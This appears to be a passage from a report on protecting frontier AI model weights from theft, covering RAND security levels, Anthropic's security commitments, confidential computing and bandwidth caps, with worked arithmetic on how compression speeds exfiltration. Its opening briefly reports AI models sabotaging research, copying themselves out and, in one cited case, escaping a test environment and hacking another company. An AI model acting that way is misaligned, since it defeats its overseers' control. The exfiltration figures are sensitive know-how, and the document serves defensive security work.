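The draft omits measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, but it treats such models as a kind of insider and says many of the same defences should help. This threat is no longer far-fetched, since O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

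Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. If it can't, a state might find it easier to recruit an employee than to defeat the enclave.

### What developers have committed to

When RAND published its security levels in 2024, developers' voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, did not yet include concrete security plans. Anthropic's later commitments show how much a security commitment depends on which attackers the company includes in it.

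An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a security standard for models at "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), which required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it was putting the standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4.

Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard by changing a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic therefore did not claim that ASL-3 security would stop a foreign intelligence service that recruited an engineer. ASL-3 doesn't correspond exactly to RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

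Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the version of 24 February 2026 a substantial update. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary, the new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because a single company might be unable to meet the higher security levels. The summary cites RAND's finding about SL5. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026 and provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external reviews.

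A company that excludes state-recruited insiders from a standard isn't predicting whether they would succeed, so anyone who wants to know whether a state could steal the weights needs other evidence.

Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft, but these contributions don't commit any of the three companies to meeting it.

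### Why weights differ from a signing key

A company can use a signing key without taking it out of a hardware security module. Weights are harder to isolate because the developer has to load them into the chips that run the model, usually on many machines and sometimes in several data centres. Ordinary chips also need the weights unencrypted while running the model. Secret sharing doesn't solve this problem, because it would protect the weights only while the pieces were apart.

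The software around the weights also makes them harder to protect. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with one of the researchers behind RAND's levels, Nevo calls machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". Developers build it quickly from many components written by other people, and often nobody has audited the software built into the chips.

Theft of weights is also permanent, since a developer can't cancel a stolen model the way Microsoft cancelled its stolen key. The thief can run it on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can retrain it to remove the safeguards. A better model may come out a few months later, but Nevo points out that this doesn't help if the stolen one can already do something terrible.

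However, weights are much larger than a signing key, which fits in a short text message. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Nobody can memorise them or photograph them from a screen, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of the know-how used to train a model.

People also rarely have a good reason to move a full set of weights. A developer might do so when opening a new data centre, but researchers can run thousands of experiments without downloading a copy. An unexpected transfer of several terabytes from a weight server is therefore much easier to recognise as theft than a download of source code, which programmers make every day.

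### Defences that take the breach as given

If an intruder controls a researcher's laptop at an AI developer, the safety of the weights depends first on how many copies exist and where they are. RAND recommends that developers keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where employees can't freely make more copies. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. An intruder who controlled one of those laptops could take the weights without having to get past the developer's other defences.

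If the laptop holds no copy of the weights, the intruder has to go through an interface to the servers that store them. A narrow interface might accept a question and return only the model's answer, so the intruder could use the model but not read its weights. Designing such an interface takes care, because even a seemingly harmless function can leak the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single number from the weights, which someone could call often enough to copy the whole model.

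Researchers need to do more than ask a model questions and read its answers, so RAND suggests letting some of them run their own programs near the weights, with a strict limit on what the programs can send out. Others could work freely in a room that has no outside connections and that no electronic devices can enter or leave. For SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run programs near the weights, 50 to work in the isolated room, and 20 to make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

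Two-person approval protects against an intruder who has taken over one person's account, and against a dishonest employee acting alone. RAND's plan requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve copying the full weights. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access must also wait at least 24 hours, so an intruder with two stolen accounts can't propose and approve a change overnight. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, reports that Anthropic requires several employees with separate keys or credentials to jointly approve access to its most sensitive weights. But these rules fail if an intruder can take over the system that checks the approvals.

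Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from an intruder who has reached the server. It keeps them encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, which holds the decryption key and runs only approved code. An intruder who controls the rest of the server should then see only encrypted weights going in and the model's answers coming out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and vendors don't claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks. An attacker may also be able to extract data by combining individually harmless operations.

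### Two terabytes through a narrow connection

The last of these defences is a cap on outgoing data. A developer can connect the weight servers to the outside world through hardware that physically can't send data above a certain speed. Even an intruder who controls every machine inside can't make the connection faster. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to hold even if nobody detects the intruder.

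Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) and the cap is 1 megabyte (1 million bytes) per second. Sending them all would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, and longer if customers' answers used part of the connection.

Those 23 days protect the weights only if somebody notices the theft. If defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing it each day, the thief has about a 30 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed (0.95 to the power of 23). If the daily chance is 20 per cent, the thief's chance falls to less than 1 per cent.

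The thief may not need to send all 2 terabytes, though. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink it at least 16-fold with little loss of quality. The theft in the example would then take about a day and a half, and even defenders with a 20 per cent chance of detecting it each day would miss it about 72 per cent of the time.

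RAND had allowed for some of this by advising developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size, partly because a thief might need only some of them. Its suggested caps are also far stricter than 1 megabyte per second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time after 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second (the example) | 23 days | 1.4 days |
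| 50 gigabytes per month (RAND, for an isolated SL5 network) | 3 years 4 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights per year (RAND, SL4) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1 per cent of the weights per year (RAND, for researchers' own programs at SL3) | 100 years | 6 years 3 months |

The strict caps are hard to combine with a popular product. Suppose each customer receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A site capped at 1 megabyte per second could serve nearly 3 million customers, but a site that could send out only 5 per cent of a 2-terabyte model each year could serve about 9,000. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users.

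Compression can help the defender too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that a developer compress the model's answers before they leave the data centre, because text usually shrinks much more than weights do. The developer could then set a lower cap without serving fewer customers. The most capable model might send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text.

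The 23-day figure doesn't cover someone who walks out with a storage drive, because the cap limits only data sent over the cable. It also doesn't cover an insider with permission to make copies, a backup outside the capped network, or a supplier who has tampered with the device that enforces the cap. In the SL5 draft, staff would move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which they would have to guard as carefully as the cable. A rival might also get much of what it wanted without stealing the weights, by training an imitation on the model's answers.

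A cap can therefore make stealing the weights over a breached network slow, or too slow to be worth attempting. The more easily the attacker could use one of the other routes, the less the cap lowers the overall chance of losing the weights.

### Whether a state's best effort can fail for two years

Some people with experience of high-security work believe that nobody can keep a file safe for years if people are using it and a leading state has made stealing it a top priority. They think RAND's measures leave out some ordinary methods of spying. They also doubt that any company would accept the isolation and supplier restrictions that SL5 requires, so a design that would work in theory may never be built.

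They have some historical support. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by the director of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI misuse, describes how China stole designs for the American F-35 fighter. The US government had strong reasons to protect the designs, but many companies worked on the aircraft, and the hackers got in through the less secure ones. AI developers also depend on long chains of suppliers.

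*America's Endangered AI* cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and says the United States failed to protect its assets in every one. These cases are good evidence that China can steal well-guarded secrets but, as with other records of thefts, we can't use them to work out how often it fails.

Other people define security as a probability. They might call weights secure against a state if a top-priority effort to steal them would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. Under this definition, the state may still succeed. The two sides also have something specific to disagree about, since many pessimists would say that no developer can reach even 80 per cent.

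Part of the disagreement may be about time. Suppose a developer achieves an 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights safe for two years, and the risk stays the same from year to year. The chance that the weights are still safe falls to 57 per cent after five years and 33 per cent after ten. The developer could therefore meet its two-year target even if critics are right that it probably can't protect the weights for a decade.

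The number of attackers also matters. If three states each had an independent 15 per cent chance of success over two years, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 39 per cent. A developer that met the target against each state would therefore still miss it overall.

The Palisade talk falls between the two positions. Its speaker, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, said that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that the cost forces them to choose which ones to attack. The speaker guessed that most AI companies were then between SL2 and SL3, and that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Even so, the speaker called the problem "quite solvable", because it requires no new fundamental science.

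The public record of stolen weights can't settle the matter. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. It didn't attribute either leak to a state. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model whose developer keeps them private.

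That is only mildly reassuring, because a state could run a stolen model without contacting its developer. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Estimating the chance of theft requires knowing how badly particular states want the weights, how many people they would assign, and whether they could recruit an employee with permission to make copies. "Assume breach" provides none of this information, nor any evidence about whether the chips, approval rules and caps at a given developer work as intended.

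Developers can test some of those defences directly. At SL4, RAND recommends that a team start on the server that holds the weights and try to get information out, while software on the same server continually tries to contact the internet. This is an assumed-breach exercise, and if good testers repeatedly failed to get information out, the pessimists would have less reason to expect a theft over the network. They could still expect a state to bribe someone, which the test doesn't cover.
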